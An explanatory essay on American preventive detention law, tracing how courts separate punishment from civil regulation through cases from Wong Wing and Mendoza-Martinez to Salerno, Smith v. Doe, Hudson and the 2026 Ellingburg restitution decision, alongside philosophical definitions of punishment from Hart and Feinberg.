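# Regulatory and Punitive Detention in American Law, from United States v. Salerno to Kansas v. Hendricks

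## Punishment, regulation and what depends on the difference

Preventive detention is confinement that the state imposes because of what it expects a person to do, rather than as a sentence for something the person has done. American governments use it on arrestees whom a judge thinks too dangerous to release before trial, on some people with mental illness, and in wartime on citizens of enemy countries. If courts class the confinement as civil and nonpunitive, it is regulatory detention, and the constitutional rules on criminal punishment do not apply. Much of the modern law comes from two decisions. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the US Supreme Court upheld the detention of dangerous defendants before trial. Ten years later, in *Kansas v. Hendricks*, it upheld the confinement of a sex offender after his prison term ended.

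Two people can be held in identical conditions but have different legal protections, depending on whether their detention counts as punishment. One may be serving five years for armed robbery, while the other is held because a judge found that she would probably hurt someone if released. The robber had a right to a jury and to proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and the legislature cannot now lengthen his sentence. The woman may have had only a hearing before a judge, with a lower standard of proof, and she may not know when she will be released. Courts accept this difference because, under *Salerno*, detention by itself does not prove that the government has punished anyone.

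### The constitutional provisions

Seven protections come up repeatedly in the cases:

- Due process (Fifth Amendment, and the Fourteenth for the states): the government may not take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law.
- Double jeopardy (Fifth Amendment): it may not try or punish a person twice for the same offence.
- Self-incrimination (Fifth Amendment): it may not force a person to give evidence against himself in a criminal case.
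- Jury trial (Sixth Amendment): a person facing a criminal prosecution has a right to a speedy and public trial before an impartial jury.
- Ex post facto laws (Article I): neither Congress nor a state may create or increase criminal punishment for conduct that has already taken place.
- Excessive bail (Eighth Amendment): courts may not demand bail out of proportion to the interest it serves.
- Cruel and unusual punishment (Eighth Amendment): the government may not inflict it.

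Due process covers any loss of liberty. Most of the other constitutional protections relevant to detention apply only when there is a crime, a prosecution or a punishment, so whether a detained person has them depends on what those words mean.

### What makes a burden a punishment

Most scholars start from a definition by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who drew on earlier work by Antony Flew. Thomsen (2022), in *What is punishment?*, sets out its five elements. Punishment (1) involves pain or something else that people normally find unpleasant, (2) is imposed for an offence against legal rules, (3) falls on an actual or supposed offender for that offence, (4) is administered intentionally by people other than the offender, and (5) is administered under the authority of the legal system whose rules the offence broke.

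Hart offered this only as the standard case, and some cases don't fit it. Thomsen imagines a magistrate who breaks a taboo of her own community, presides over her own trial and sentences herself to exile. She seems to have punished herself, even though her case does not meet the fourth element. For detention, though, the important element is the link to an offence. The robber is held for the robbery, while his neighbour is held for something that has not happened. The distinction is rarely so clear in practice, since the statutes in both *Salerno* and *Hendricks* reached only people whom the state had already charged with a crime or convicted of one.

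Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher, argued in 1965 that definitions of this kind leave out the condemnation involved in punishment. A parking ticket is also an unpleasant, deliberate, official response to a broken rule, but few people would put it in the same category as prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* explains that Feinberg grouped parking tickets with demotions and failing grades as "nonpunitive penalties". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) includes condemnation in its own working account, which describes legal punishment as something the authorities intend to be both burdensome and reprobative.

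Feinberg wrote of the prisoner that "the very walls of his cell condemn him". This makes it hard to distinguish punishment from regulatory detention, because the walls are the same in both. Skillen, in *How to Say Things with Walls* (1980), noticed that Feinberg sometimes treats punishment as a whole as the symbol of disapproval, and sometimes the hard treatment itself, such as the cell or the gallows. If the cell itself expresses disapproval, it presumably does so for the dangerous detainee too, or at least her neighbours will take it that way. She avoids that disapproval if it is expressed by the conviction and sentence instead. American courts lean towards this second view, looking first at what the legislature set out to do and much less at how the confinement feels to the person detained.

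Intention also separates punishment from taxation. The state knows that taxes burden people but does not intend the burden, and it would have no reason to object if it could raise the same money painlessly. A punishment that nobody minded, by contrast, would have failed in its purpose. Quarantine resembles taxation in this respect. Health officials who confine an infectious traveller to a ward are not accusing her of anything, and they would have no reason to hold her once she recovered.

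Preventive detention is harder to classify. Its stated purpose is to prevent harm rather than to make anyone suffer, which makes it similar to quarantine. But it works by taking away a person's liberty, whereas a taxpayer's annoyance is only a side effect of a tax. Its purpose doesn't clearly separate it from punishment either, because incapacitation, which means preventing harm by making a person physically unable to cause it, is also a standard reason for sending convicted people to prison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, however, that some theorists deny incapacitation is a punitive aim.

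Compensation, like punishment, is linked to a past wrong, but it aims to repair the victim's loss. The philosopher Don E. Scheid expressly excludes it from legal punishment, which he defines as some hardship other than any unpleasantness involved in compensating the victim. The procedure usually differs too. A person injured by a libel decides whether to sue, for example, whereas the whole political community is the accuser in a criminal case.

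One payment can serve both purposes, however, as a recent case shows. Holsey Ellingburg robbed a bank in 1995. In 1996 Congress made restitution to victims mandatory for certain crimes and extended the period for which offenders owed it, and a court then ordered Ellingburg to pay $7,567.25. Under the older law his debt would have expired in 2016. In 2023, after his release, he received a notice that he owed $13,476 with interest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ellingburg v. United States* (2026). He argued that the extension was an ex post facto law, which it could be only if restitution was punishment.

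In *Ellingburg v. United States* (2026), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that restitution under the federal statute was punishment. The statute described restitution as a penalty. A court could order it only at sentencing after a conviction, with the government, not the victim, as the opposing party, and victims had no power to start or settle the process. Congress clearly also wanted to compensate victims, but that purpose does not make a law civil if its text and structure show an intention to punish. The justices left the lower court to consider the government's remaining arguments, including that extra time to pay does not increase the punishment.

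### Wong Wing v. United States

Deportation is the remaining comparison. In an early case, *Wong Wing v. United States* (1896), the US Supreme Court had to separate punishment from regulation within a single order. In July 1892 a customs official's complaint brought Wong Wing and three other Chinese men before a commissioner, a minor judicial officer, of the federal court in eastern Michigan. The commissioner found that they were in the country unlawfully. An act passed that May provided for up to a year's imprisonment at hard labour before removal, and he ordered them imprisoned for sixty days in the Detroit House of Correction and then deported to China. They had not been indicted by a grand jury or tried by a jury.

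The government defended the sixty days on two grounds. State courts had long allowed summary proceedings, without a jury, to send vagrants and disorderly persons to hard labour. It also argued that unlawful residence was a political offence to which the constitutional guarantee of a jury did not apply.

The justices upheld half of the scheme and rejected the rest. Congress could authorize detention for deportation, because the power to expel people would be useless if officials could not hold them while establishing their identity and arranging the journey. Such detention was "not imprisonment in a legal sense". Deportation itself was not a punishment either. Three years earlier, in *Fong Yue Ting v. United States*, the Court had described it as a method of returning a foreigner who had not met the conditions for staying, and had concluded that the right to a jury and the ban on cruel and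 unusual punishments did not apply.

Hard labour, unlike detention for deportation, was a punishment. English and American law had treated it as infamous for more than a century, and the Thirteenth Amendment permits involuntary servitude only as punishment for a crime, after conviction. Congress could make unlawful residence an offence punishable by fine or imprisonment, but it then had to provide a judicial trial to establish guilt. The men had this right even as foreigners, because the Fifth and Sixth Amendments protect every person within the territory. They won release from the sixty-day sentence, but the government could still detain them for deportation.

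The comparison is unusually well controlled because the men, the commissioner and the finding against them were the same for both halves of the order. The justices relied on the infamous character of hard labour, but the facts support another argument. Custody pending deportation helped the government to deport the men, while the sixty days at hard labour delayed deportation because they had to be served first. Punishment is the most natural explanation for a burden that does nothing for the regulatory goal, and this one delayed it. Later courts turned a version of this argument into a test of whether a restriction is excessive for the government's stated purpose.

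The decision was a narrow victory for Chinese residents. The opinion refers to "temporary confinement" without specifying how long it might last, and it places no judicial limit on Congress's power to summarily expel foreigners whose "race or habits" made them undesirable. The website Immigration History says the decision helped consign immigrants to a separate system of officials and courts with fewer protections. Someone who had lived in Detroit for years could lose a home and a livelihood without a jury trial, because the loss did not count as punishment.

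### Due process and the two questions

A detainee who cannot show that her confinement is punishment can still challenge it under the due process clause, which courts read as imposing two kinds of limit. Procedural due process requires the government to use fair procedures when it deprives someone of liberty. Substantive due process forbids conduct that "shocks the conscience" or interferes with rights essential to ordered liberty, however fair the procedure. If she complains that the judge would not let her lawyer question a witness, her complaint is procedural, and a better hearing might cure it. If she argues that no hearing could justify locking up a sane adult based on a prediction, her complaint is substantive, and only release would resolve it.

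A challenger also has to decide how much of the law to attack. The US Supreme Court said in *Salerno* that a facial challenge is the hardest kind to win, because the challenger must show that there are no circumstances in which the law would be valid. In an as-applied challenge, the court considers only whether the law is valid in one person's case. Anthony Salerno and his co-defendant Vincent Cafaro brought only a facial challenge to the federal bail statute, so their defeat established that the government could lawfully detain at least some people under it. The Court did not decide whether the statute had been lawfully applied to these two men, or when a detention might last so long that it became punitive.

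Detention without conviction raises two separate questions that are easily confused. The first is whether the detention is punishment. If it is, it is normally unconstitutional; in *Salerno* the government never argued that its statute could survive as punishment. If it is not, a court must still decide whether it is an unjustified loss of liberty.

Both courts that heard the *Salerno* appeal treated the detention as regulatory, but they disagreed about whether it was constitutional. The court of appeals assumed that the detention was regulatory and still struck the statute down, reasoning that due process forbids a total loss of liberty simply as a means of preventing future crimes. The Supreme Court accepted that the detention was regulatory, then considered separately whether it was justified, and reversed. It held that public safety can outweigh a person's liberty when the government's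 interest is strong enough and the law is narrow enough.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, in dissent, thought the majority relied far too heavily on classifying detention as regulation rather than punishment. He imagined that Congress finds, plausibly, that unemployed people commit a large share of violent crime and that much of it happens at night, and so allows judges to impose a dusk-to-dawn curfew on anyone without a job. Congress has no wish to punish the unemployed, and public safety is a legitimate goal. Marshall argued that, by the majority's reasoning, the curfew would be mere regulation and would raise no further due process question. This is not quite fair to the majority, which also weighed liberty against safety. But the example is a good one, because the curfew is wrong for reasons that have very little to do with whether it is a punishment.

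Hart had warned philosophers about a similar shortcut, which he called a "definitional stop". If someone defines punishment so that only the guilty can receive it, punishing the innocent becomes impossible by definition. As Thomsen points out, the moral problem remains, since one still has to ask whether the state may do something very similar to innocent people under another name. Similarly, a court that classes a detention as regulatory has settled which constitutional rules apply, but it still has to decide whether the government may keep the person detained.

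Both questions would arise for an AI system if the law ever recognised one as a person with rights, which no legal system now does. Suppose a government feared what such a system would do next and ordered a pause, a reversible suspension that preserves its weights (learned parameters) and current state. The system would lose its freedom to act without having been convicted of anything. Hart's definition of punishment would not exclude the pause merely because the system is not human. The definition requires a human punisher but refers to the other party only as an "offender", and Nicolas Nayfeld's revised version uses the term "a being".

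## The seven factors of Kennedy v. Mendoza-Martinez

When it is unclear whether a law punishes or regulates, American courts usually consider seven factors. These come from *Kennedy v. Mendoza-Martinez* (1963), a U.S. Supreme Court case about citizenship rather than detention. Two Americans had lost their nationality without a trial, and the justices had to decide whether that loss was a punishment.

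### The two men

Mendoza-Martinez was an American citizen by birth who also held Mexican nationality through his parents. In 1942 he went to Mexico, solely to avoid military service as he later admitted, and he stayed until November 1946. After returning, he pleaded guilty to draft evasion and served a sentence of a year and a day. He then lived in the United States undisturbed until 1953, when officials began proceedings to deport him as a foreigner. They relied on a statute that had taken effect in September 1944, while he was in Mexico. It withdrew citizenship from any American who left the country or stayed abroad during wartime or a national emergency to avoid military service. Because the loss was automatic and required no prior hearing, the government considered him to have lost his citizenship in 1944.

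Joseph Cort, a doctor from Boston, went to England in 1951 to take up a research post at Cambridge. He had belonged to the Communist Party as a medical student, and he said he believed the draft was a pretext for bringing him home to face a congressional subpoena or a prosecution. He ignored an order to report for military service in September 1953. When Britain refused to renew his residence permit, he moved to Prague. In 1959 he applied for an American passport, saying he wanted to return and meet his draft obligations. The State Department replied that he was no longer a citizen. Cort had no other nationality, so this left him stateless.

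The justices ruled for both men, five to four. Justice Arthur Goldberg wrote for the majority that the loss of citizenship was a punishment, and that the Fifth and Sixth Amendments therefore required a criminal trial first, with an indictment, a jury and a lawyer. He rejected the government's argument that it was enough for the men to be able to contest their status in court afterwards. Mendoza-Martinez's conviction for draft evasion did not meet this requirement either, because that crime did not include leaving or staying outside the country to avoid service.

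### How much the factors mattered in 1963

Goldberg listed the seven factors in a single sentence, with footnotes to the earlier decisions behind each one, including *Wong Wing*. Lawyers now cite the case for this list, but it had very little effect on the decision. Goldberg wrote that the factors supported his conclusion but that a detailed examination of them was "unnecessary", because the history of the statute settled the matter. He spent about the next fifteen pages on that history.

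The history began with a Civil War act of 1865 that took away the citizenship rights of deserters and men who fled the draft, "in addition to the other lawful penalties of the crime of desertion". Members of Congress argued over whether the act was an ex post facto law, but both sides assumed that the loss was a penalty. Pennsylvania's highest court called the act "highly penal" in 1866 and required a court-martial conviction before anyone lost his rights. Congress repealed the part about draft evasion in 1940. Four years later Attorney General Francis Biddle asked for a similar provision, citing the old law as precedent. He wrote that men who had fled could already face prosecution, but that it seemed proper for them to lose their citizenship as well. The senator managing the bill said that such people "should be penalized in some measure".

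Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting, saw nothing to learn from a law that a different Congress had passed in 1865. He thought the Congress of 1944 could reasonably have wanted to protect wartime morale, which might suffer if people knew that fugitives planned to return after the victory and resume their old lives. Justice William Brennan replied in a concurrence that taking away citizenship could raise morale only because people would see it as retribution, the same way the stocks and the rack might raise it.

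Brennan has the stronger argument here. If a government can achieve a purpose only by making wrongdoers suffer, that purpose is not really an alternative to punishment. He also noticed that the statute hardly affected fugitives who meant to stay away for good, since they had no use for a right to return. It hurt people like Mendoza-Martinez, who had already come back and served his sentence, and Cort, who said he wanted to come back.

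Goldberg wrote that in future cases courts must consider the factors when there is no conclusive evidence that Congress meant a law to be penal. Such evidence is usually missing, because few legislators state a punitive purpose as openly as the senators did in 1865 and 1944.

### The list

1. Affirmative disability or restraint. A prison cell is the plainest example. A duty to return a form once a year is a nuisance, but it hardly restrains anyone.
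2. Historical treatment as punishment. Banishment qualifies, since English law used it as a punishment for centuries. The confinement of people with dangerous mental illness does not, because courts have traditionally regarded it as nonpunitive, a point on which the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kansas v. Hendricks* relies.
3. Scienter, which means guilty knowledge or intent. The 1944 statute required it, because it reached only people who left or stayed away for the purpose of avoiding service. An earlier law did not: it took citizenship from an American woman who married a foreigner, whether or not she meant to give it up.
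4. The traditional aims of punishment, which Goldberg gave as retribution and deterrence. Whipping a thief serves both. Quarantine serves neither, since officials do not blame the patient and the threat of a locked ward does not stop people falling ill.
5. Behaviour that is already a crime. Draft evasion carried up to five years in prison. Voting in a foreign election could also cost an American his citizenship, but it was not a crime.
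6. A rational connection to some purpose other than punishment. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Brown* contains a good example, a rule denying licences for dangerous machinery to people with a disease that causes uncontrollable seizures. The pillory has no comparable purpose.
7. Excessiveness in relation to that other purpose. Keeping people with seizures away from dangerous machinery is not excessive. Barring them from every paid job would be.

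A "yes" points towards punishment on every factor except the sixth, where a rational nonpunitive purpose is evidence of regulation. Goldberg warned that the factors "may often point in differing directions", and he did not weight or rank them. Two judges can therefore agree on all seven answers and still disagree about whether a law is punitive. In *Hudson v. United States* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the approach of an earlier case, which had let gross disproportion between a sanction and the harm decide the question alone.

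### Smith v. Doe

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith v. Doe* (2003) illustrates the factors most fully. In 1994 Alaska required convicted sex offenders to register, including people who had committed their crimes before the law passed. Those with a single, non-aggravated offence had to confirm their details every year for fifteen years, while those with an aggravated offence or multiple offences had to do so every three months for life. The state published offenders' names, photographs, addresses and employers on the internet. Two men who had left prison in 1990 after convictions for sexually abusing minors argued that the law punished them retroactively.

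They lost by six votes to three. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, first accepted that Alaska's legislature had meant the scheme to be civil. He then used the factors to assess whether its effects were still punitive, and required "the clearest proof" that they were.

On the history factor, the men compared the register to colonial punishments such as the pillory or branding a thief with a "T". Justice Kennedy answered that those punishments put the offender before a crowd or drove him out of the community, while Alaska was publishing accurate information, most of it already public. He compared searching the website for a name to visiting an archive. He also reasoned that registration laws were too recent to count as a traditional punishment.

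Justice Kennedy found no serious restraint either. Registrants had to tell the authorities if they grew a beard, borrowed a car or sought psychiatric treatment, but they did not need permission, and they could live and work where they liked. The lower court had feared that nobody would employ them. Kennedy called this conjecture, because employers could already check criminal records and the evidence showed only one man whose business had suffered in seven years.

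Alaska conceded that the register might deter crime, which is one of the aims of punishment. Justice Kennedy thought this proved little, since many government programmes deter crime without punishing anyone. The lower court had also found the scheme retributive because the length of registration depended on the seriousness of the offence. Kennedy thought the length roughly reflected the risk of reoffending.

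Justice Kennedy gave most weight to the sixth factor, the connection to public safety, which even the two men challenging the scheme accepted as a valid purpose. He did not consider the scheme excessive, although it covered every convicted sex offender regardless of whether each was still dangerous. He reasoned that a state may make categorical judgments when the burden is as light as registration. Individual assessment was appropriate in *Hendricks* because confinement was a much greater restraint. Kennedy added that the test of excess is whether the chosen means are reasonable, not whether the legislature found the best solution.

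The two remaining factors, scienter and whether the conduct was already a crime, were "of little weight" because a law about reoffending naturally starts from past crimes. The second factor had mattered more forty years earlier, when Goldberg distinguished the decisions on foreign marriages and foreign voting partly on the ground that those laws did not attach to criminal behaviour, whereas the law before him did.

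Four justices disagreed with parts of this reasoning, including Justice David Souter, who voted with the majority. Souter thought the evidence was evenly balanced and upheld the law only because courts presume that statutes are constitutional. He argued that Alaska was doing more than making public records easier to find, because it sent its own message by picking out some convictions and broadcasting them with a warning. He cited decisions from other parts of the country that described lost jobs, evictions, assaults and arson after such notices. This is a good answer to Kennedy's archive comparison, because people rarely look up a neighbour's file in an archive, while the register was meant to make sure they learned about a neighbour's convictions.

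Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Justice Stephen Breyer, applied the same factors without demanding the clearest proof and found the law punitive. The deciding factor for her was that the law was excessive. An offender could not shorten his time on the register even by proving he was no longer dangerous. One of the two men had completed treatment, and psychiatrists rated him a very low risk. He still had to report four times a year for life, even though a court had found him rehabilitated and given him custody of a minor daughter.

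Justice John Paul Stevens set the list aside and argued that a sanction is punishment if it severely restricts liberty and is imposed on everyone convicted of an offence and on nobody else. This test is easier to apply than seven unweighted factors, and it explains why registration feels like part of the sentence. But it would cover very little preventive detention. The state can detain people before trial without a conviction, and Stevens noted that a conviction was neither sufficient nor necessary for commitment under the Kansas law in *Hendricks*.

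### Three hard examples

Quarantine confines a person as much as prison does while it lasts, so the first factor points firmly towards punishment. Almost all the other factors point away from it. Public health law has long permitted quarantine, it does not depend on guilty intent or a crime, and it has an obvious medical purpose. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Hendricks* that confining people with an untreatable, highly contagious disease could hardly be called punitive, even though such confinement might never end. A patient's best argument would be that her confinement was excessive, for example if officials kept her in the ward after she had recovered.

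Losing a professional licence is less severe but harder to classify. A doctor barred from practice after a felony loses her livelihood because of a crime, which looks punitive under the first and fifth factors. But in *Hawker v. New York* (1898), the Supreme Court treated such a ban as a way to protect patients, and accepted that a legislature could apply it to every felon, including those who had reformed. *Smith v. Doe* describes occupational bans as harsher than registration but still nonpunitive.

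The U.S. Supreme Court has not upheld every occupational ban. In *Brown* (1965), it struck down a federal law that barred anyone who had been a Communist Party member in the previous five years from holding union office. The government said it wanted to prevent political strikes, not punish anyone. The majority nonetheless held that the law was a bill of attainder, an act of the legislature that punishes particular people without a trial. It reasoned that naming a disease that causes seizures is a short way of naming the danger itself, but that party membership did not show that a particular member would call a political strike. A felony conviction doesn't show that a particular doctor is dangerous either, so the distinction between the two kinds of ban is less clear than the opinion suggests. Justice Byron White complained in dissent that the majority had dropped the factor-by-factor analysis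 only two years after *Mendoza-Martinez*.

The third example comes from Justice Clarence Thomas's concurrence in the US Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Ellingburg*, which Justice Neil Gorsuch joined and which criticised the factors. Thomas imagined a legislature that imposes a retroactive $10,000 fine for something harmless, such as drinking coffee or going to the gym. Nobody could have known to avoid the fine, and the ban on ex post facto laws exists to prevent that unfairness. Yet under two of the factors, the fine would look more civil the more innocent the conduct was. Drinking coffee was not already a crime, and if the fine applied regardless of intent, there would be no scienter, so both factors would help the government.

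A court could still strike down the fine if it found that the fine had no believable purpose except punishment, or that $10,000 was excessive. But Thomas is right that the third and fifth factors can lead to the wrong result, and Stewart had noticed something similar in 1963. He doubted the majority could mean that Congress may take away citizenship without a criminal trial for marrying a foreigner, but not for fleeing the draft.

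Thomas would ask instead whether a law imposes a coercive penalty for a public wrong, meaning an injury to the community as a whole. His test would cover the coffee fine if the state imposed it as a penalty for an offence against the public. It would be less useful to someone the state detains for what she might do, because the state can say that it is not responding to any wrong.

### The problem of incapacitation

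The fourth factor causes the most trouble in detention cases because incapacitation is an aim of both civil and criminal law. Goldberg's two aims, retribution and deterrence, leave it out, but the majority in *Brown* counted prevention as a purpose of punishment too. It reasoned that a prison sentence is still punishment even if one reason for it is to stop the prisoner from hurting anyone else. In *Hendricks*, however, the majority called incapacitation a legitimate aim of civil law. Breyer pointed out in his dissent that William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, had described it as an aim of criminal punishment.

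The fourth factor, whether a sanction promotes the traditional aims of punishment, cannot separate a dangerous prisoner from a dangerous detainee, whether or not incapacitation counts as one of those aims. If a court counts it, every preventive detention meets the factor, and so does quarantine. If the court leaves it out, some ordinary sentences start to look civil, though nobody doubts that they are punishment. Justice Stevens noted in *Smith v. Doe* that the main justification for "three strikes" laws, which impose long sentences on repeat offenders, is the risk of reoffending.

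Justice Kennedy wrote in his *Hendricks* concurrence that incapacitation is a goal of both criminal and civil confinement, while retribution and general deterrence (discouraging other people by example) belong to the criminal system alone. Six years later, his opinion in *Smith v. Doe* held that a deterrent purpose does not make a law punitive. The two statements are compatible if civil laws may deter people incidentally but may not confine one person as a warning to others. In practice, though, this leaves retribution as the only aim that reliably marks a law as punishment, and a careful legislature will not state retribution as a purpose.

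Incapacitation also affects the sixth factor, the nonpunitive purpose. A government will defend a detention law as serving public safety, which the law achieves by incapacitating people. That defense succeeds only if incapacitation is not itself a punitive aim, which is the point in dispute. Once a court accepts the defense, almost any law for detaining dangerous people will satisfy the sixth factor, and the outcome will depend mostly on the seventh. *Salerno* relied on only those two factors. The protection the seventh provides depends on how strictly judges apply it, and Kennedy and Ginsburg reached opposite conclusions about the same Alaskan registry.

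## The legislature's label and the demand for clearest proof

Kennedy and Ginsburg disagreed about Alaska's register partly because only Kennedy demanded "the clearest proof" that it was punitive. That burden is part of a two-stage test. Judges first ask whether the legislature intended a measure to be civil or criminal, and they consider the seven factors only if it intended a civil one. A legislature that gives a measure a civil label, by indicating that it is civil and not criminal, therefore starts with a large advantage.

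### The two stages

Suppose a state wants to confine people it thinks likely to start forest fires, before any of them has lit one. At the first stage, a judge asks whether the legislature meant the confinement as a punishment or as a civil measure. Justice Thomas, in his concurrence in the US Supreme Court's *Ellingburg* decision, counted five kinds of evidence that the justices have used to answer this question:

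1. Words. The act might call the confinement "civil commitment" or "imprisonment".
2. Place in the code. Legislators can put the act among the health laws or among the criminal laws.
3. Stated aims. Committee reports and speeches may dwell on public safety, or on making fire-raisers pay.
4. Procedures. An act that provides the safeguards of a criminal trial looks criminal, and one that omits them looks civil.
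5. Enforcement. Giving the job to health officials instead of prosecutors suggests a civil measure.

If this evidence shows an intention to punish, the confinement counts as punishment and the inquiry ends. If it shows a civil intention, the detainee must show by the clearest proof that the confinement is so punitive in purpose or effect that it negates the legislature's intention. Judges usually apply the *Mendoza-Martinez* factors at this stage.

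The legislature controls all five kinds of evidence. The fourth is also circular, because when a detainee complains that she had no jury, the missing jury counts as evidence that she had no right to one.

### United States v. Ward

The modern wording of the test comes from a dispute over a $500 penalty. In March 1975 oil escaped from a pit at a drilling site near Enid, Oklahoma, and reached a creek that feeds the Arkansas River system. Federal law required the person in charge to report the spill or face a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. L. O. Ward, who leased the site, reported it. The Coast Guard then assessed the penalty, which a trial judge later halved because of the amount of oil spilled and Ward's hard work to clean it up.

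Ward argued that the government had forced him to give evidence against himself. That protection applies only in a criminal case, so he had to show that the penalty was criminal. In *United States v. Ward* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court decided that it was not. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, started with the statute's wording. Congress had called this a "civil penalty", and the label carried extra weight because the preceding subparagraph set out criminal penalties for failing to report, so Congress presumably understood the difference.

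At the second stage, Rehnquist thought only one factor helped Ward, that an 1899 act already made the same discharge a crime. He discounted it because Congress had passed the two laws seventy years apart. He dismissed the other six without discussing them.

Ward's fallback argument relied on some older cases, beginning with *Boyd v. United States* (1886), in which the justices had treated certain forfeitures as "quasi-criminal" and let the owner refuse to incriminate himself, although the proceedings were civil in form. Rehnquist distinguished those cases and added that it would be anomalous for one penalty to be criminal under one clause of the Constitution and civil under all the others. This makes the classification close to all or nothing, so a detainee will struggle to argue that her confinement is enough like punishment to entitle her to one or two of the criminal protections but not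 the rest.

Justice Stevens, the only dissenter, pointed out that the penalty did not pay for the clean-up, for which the operator was separately liable. He agreed with the lower court that the penalty was retribution for causing the spill. Justice Harry Blackmun, who voted with the majority but wrote separately, answered that the money went into a fund for cleaning up spills. Stevens himself called the case close, and when courts demand the clearest proof, the government wins close cases.

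### Halper's detour

Nine years later the justices unanimously disregarded the label. Irwin Halper, who managed a medical laboratory in New York, sent 65 false claims to Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. He charged $12 each time for a service worth $3, and the overpayments came to $585. A court sentenced him to two years in prison and fined him $5,000. The government then sued him under a civil statute with a penalty of $2,000 per false claim, for a total of more than $130,000. The trial judge put the government's expenses at no more than $16,000.

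Justice Blackmun's opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. Halper* (1989) held that the labels "criminal" and "civil" were "not of paramount importance" in deciding whether the government had punished someone twice. Because double jeopardy protects individuals, a court had to look at what the government had done to Halper himself. A civil sanction was punishment if it could not fairly be explained as solely compensating the government for its loss, but only as also serving retribution or deterrence. Halper's penalty was more than 220 times the overpayment. The justices agreed that this looked like a second punishment, but they sent the case back so that the government could try to prove higher costs.

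Blackmun described his rule as one for "the rare case" of a person who commits many small frauds, but his reasoning applied much more broadly. If a sanction is punishment whenever it also deters, nearly every civil fine is punishment, because agencies set fines partly to deter others.

### Hudson v. United States

John Hudson controlled two very small banks in western Oklahoma. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, concluded that he and two colleagues had arranged loans to other people that were really for Hudson. He needed the money to recover bank stock he had pledged against loans in default. According to the agency, the scheme cost the banks almost $900,000 and contributed to their failure. The agency assessed penalties of $100,000 against Hudson and $50,000 against each of the others, then settled for $16,500, $15,000 and $12,500. All three men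 also agreed to stay out of banking unless the regulators permitted it in writing. In 1992 a grand jury indicted them over the same loans, and they argued that the prosecution would put them in double jeopardy.

The U.S. Supreme Court let the prosecution proceed and largely abandoned *Halper*. Rehnquist, by now Chief Justice, objected that *Halper* had skipped the first stage and had judged the sanction imposed on one man, although *Mendoza-Martinez* required courts to judge the statute on its face. He also thought the *Halper* test was unworkable because all civil penalties have some deterrent effect. The Double Jeopardy Clause is supposed to stop the government from even attempting to punish someone again, yet if the civil case came second, nobody could know whether the Constitution forbade it until it ended in a judgment.

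Defendants had begun to use *Halper* to challenge the loss of a pilot's licence, eviction from subsidised housing and even prosecution for escaping from prison when the prison had already disciplined them for the escape. Stevens replied that the appeals courts had rejected the double jeopardy claim in all seven cases on Rehnquist's list, which suggests that the problem was fairly small.

Under the restored test, the government won easily. Congress had called the money penalties "civil". It had not labelled the ban from banking, but it had authorized banking agencies to impose the ban, and the majority treated this as prima facie evidence that Congress intended the ban to be civil. A legislature can therefore get most of the benefit of the civil label without using it.

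At the second stage, the majority found that neither sanction had historically been treated as punishment. The government had been able to recover fixed sums in civil proceedings since 1789, and a ban only withdraws a privilege. Neither sanction depended on bad intent. The penalties would deter other bankers, but they also helped to keep banks stable. A ban on working in banks was also nothing like imprisonment.

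The comparison with imprisonment helps a detainee. Hudson lost on the first factor because exclusion from an industry is so unlike prison, and no government can claim the same of a locked ward. The rule that courts judge a statute on its face hurts her, though, because it excludes much of the evidence of how the state has treated her.

### How clear "clearest" has to be

In a separate opinion in *Hudson v. United States*, Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Ginsburg, agreed that Hudson should lose but objected to the "clearest proof" standard. He argued that the Court did not follow this standard in practice and that, "in fact if not in theory", it simply applied the factors.

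Breyer's example was a 1994 decision, *Department of Revenue of Montana v. Kurth Ranch*. Montana taxed the possession of illegal drugs, and the justices held that collecting the tax amounted to a second criminal prosecution. The tax was remarkably high, was plainly meant to deter, and was collected only after the taxpayer had been arrested for the same conduct. It also applied to drugs that the state might already have destroyed. Breyer read this reasoning as an ordinary weighing of factors, and he wanted to discard the "clearest proof" language as misleading. He also thought a normally civil penalty might still amount to criminal punishment in special circumstances, as he believed it had for Halper.

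Souter took a middle position in the same case. He accepted that a challenger should carry a substantial burden, but he thought that how clear the proof must be depends on the strength of the evidence that the law is civil. The phrase "clearest proof" goes back to *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), where the challenger could point to no objective signs of a punitive purpose. Souter also warned against assuming that such proof would always be rare, because governments were making increasing use of civil forfeitures, from which they profited.

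Breyer's evidence is a single tax case, and burdens of this kind do seem to matter. In *Smith v. Doe*, the ordinary presumption in favour of statutes was enough to settle Souter's vote. That vote did not decide the case, but such a vote could decide a closer one. Souter's reading of "clearest" would help challengers most where little else about a measure supports its civil label.

### Ellingburg v. United States

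The Supreme Court decided Holsey Ellingburg's restitution case without applying the seven factors. A judge had sentenced him to 322 months in prison for the bank robbery, and the Congressional Research Service records that he paid $2,154 in restitution while in prison. After his release, his parole officer told him to pay $100 a month towards the rest. He sued without a lawyer and lost in the lower courts. By the time the justices heard the case, the government had come to agree with him that restitution was punishment, so they appointed an outside lawyer, John Bash, to defend the ruling against Ellingburg.

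Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for a unanimous US Supreme Court on 20 January 2026, relied on the text and structure of the statute to decide the question. Congress had called restitution a penalty and placed the provisions in Title 18, which covers federal crimes. For misdemeanours, restitution can replace both prison and fines. A court can imprison an offender who fails to pay if the alternatives would not adequately serve "the purposes of punishment and deterrence". Kavanaugh concluded that restitution under the statute was "plainly criminal punishment". He said that these features together were sufficient, without saying that all of them were necessary.

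Bash had relied on Congress's wish to compensate victims, but Kavanaugh held that an intention to punish "ends the inquiry" whatever other aims accompany it. This ought to help challengers at the first stage, since they need to show only that punishment was one of the legislature's aims. In practice the rule applies only when the legislature puts its punitive purpose in the statute, and a legislature that wants both to punish and to contain dangerous people can usually mention only containment.

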